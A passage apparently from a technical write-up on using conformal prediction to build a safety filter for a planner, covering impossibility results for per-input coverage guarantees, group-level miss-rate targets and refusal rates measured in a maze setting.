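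The obvious wish is a guarantee for every single scene. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate an earlier proof that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. For a numerical outcome, a method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, unless some exact inputs have a positive probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a form that also covers the labels "safe" and "unsafe". If the set of labels C(x) is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − ξ at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then

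P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ξ for every input x and every label y,

provided again that no exact input has a positive probability.

This makes a gate unusable if it opens only when the set excludes "unsafe". With ξ = 2%, the set must include "unsafe" for at least 98% of calibration sets, even when the image shows an empty corridor, so the gate would open there for at most 2% of them. This happens because no exact image occurs twice, which is also the reason behind Barber's 2020 result on individual probabilities.

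A weaker guarantee could cover every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues show that a stricter limit on the average miss rate is enough to provide it. If every group that makes up at least a tenth of all hazards must have a miss rate of at most 2%, the designer can set the overall target to 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, because a group of that size with a higher miss rate would by itself push the overall rate above 0.2%. They also prove, for prediction intervals, that no method without assumptions can do essentially better than this. In the maze, a target of 0.2% raised the refusal rate from 30% to 67% on the planner's latent and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists further results on how hard it is to achieve even relaxed versions of the guarantee.

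Groups are much easier to protect when the designer can name them in advance, as Marques and Berenson did with types of ground. To hold the miss rate on block hazards alone to 2%, conformal prediction needs at least 49 recorded block hazards. Where hazards are rare, the method of Feldman and colleagues can help, because its nearest-neighbour score lets the same examples serve for both training and calibration. But a separate threshold for each group cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded. A filter that used the planner's latent and refused 98% of the hazardous scenes in the 600 pairs would also refuse 98% of their safe counterparts.
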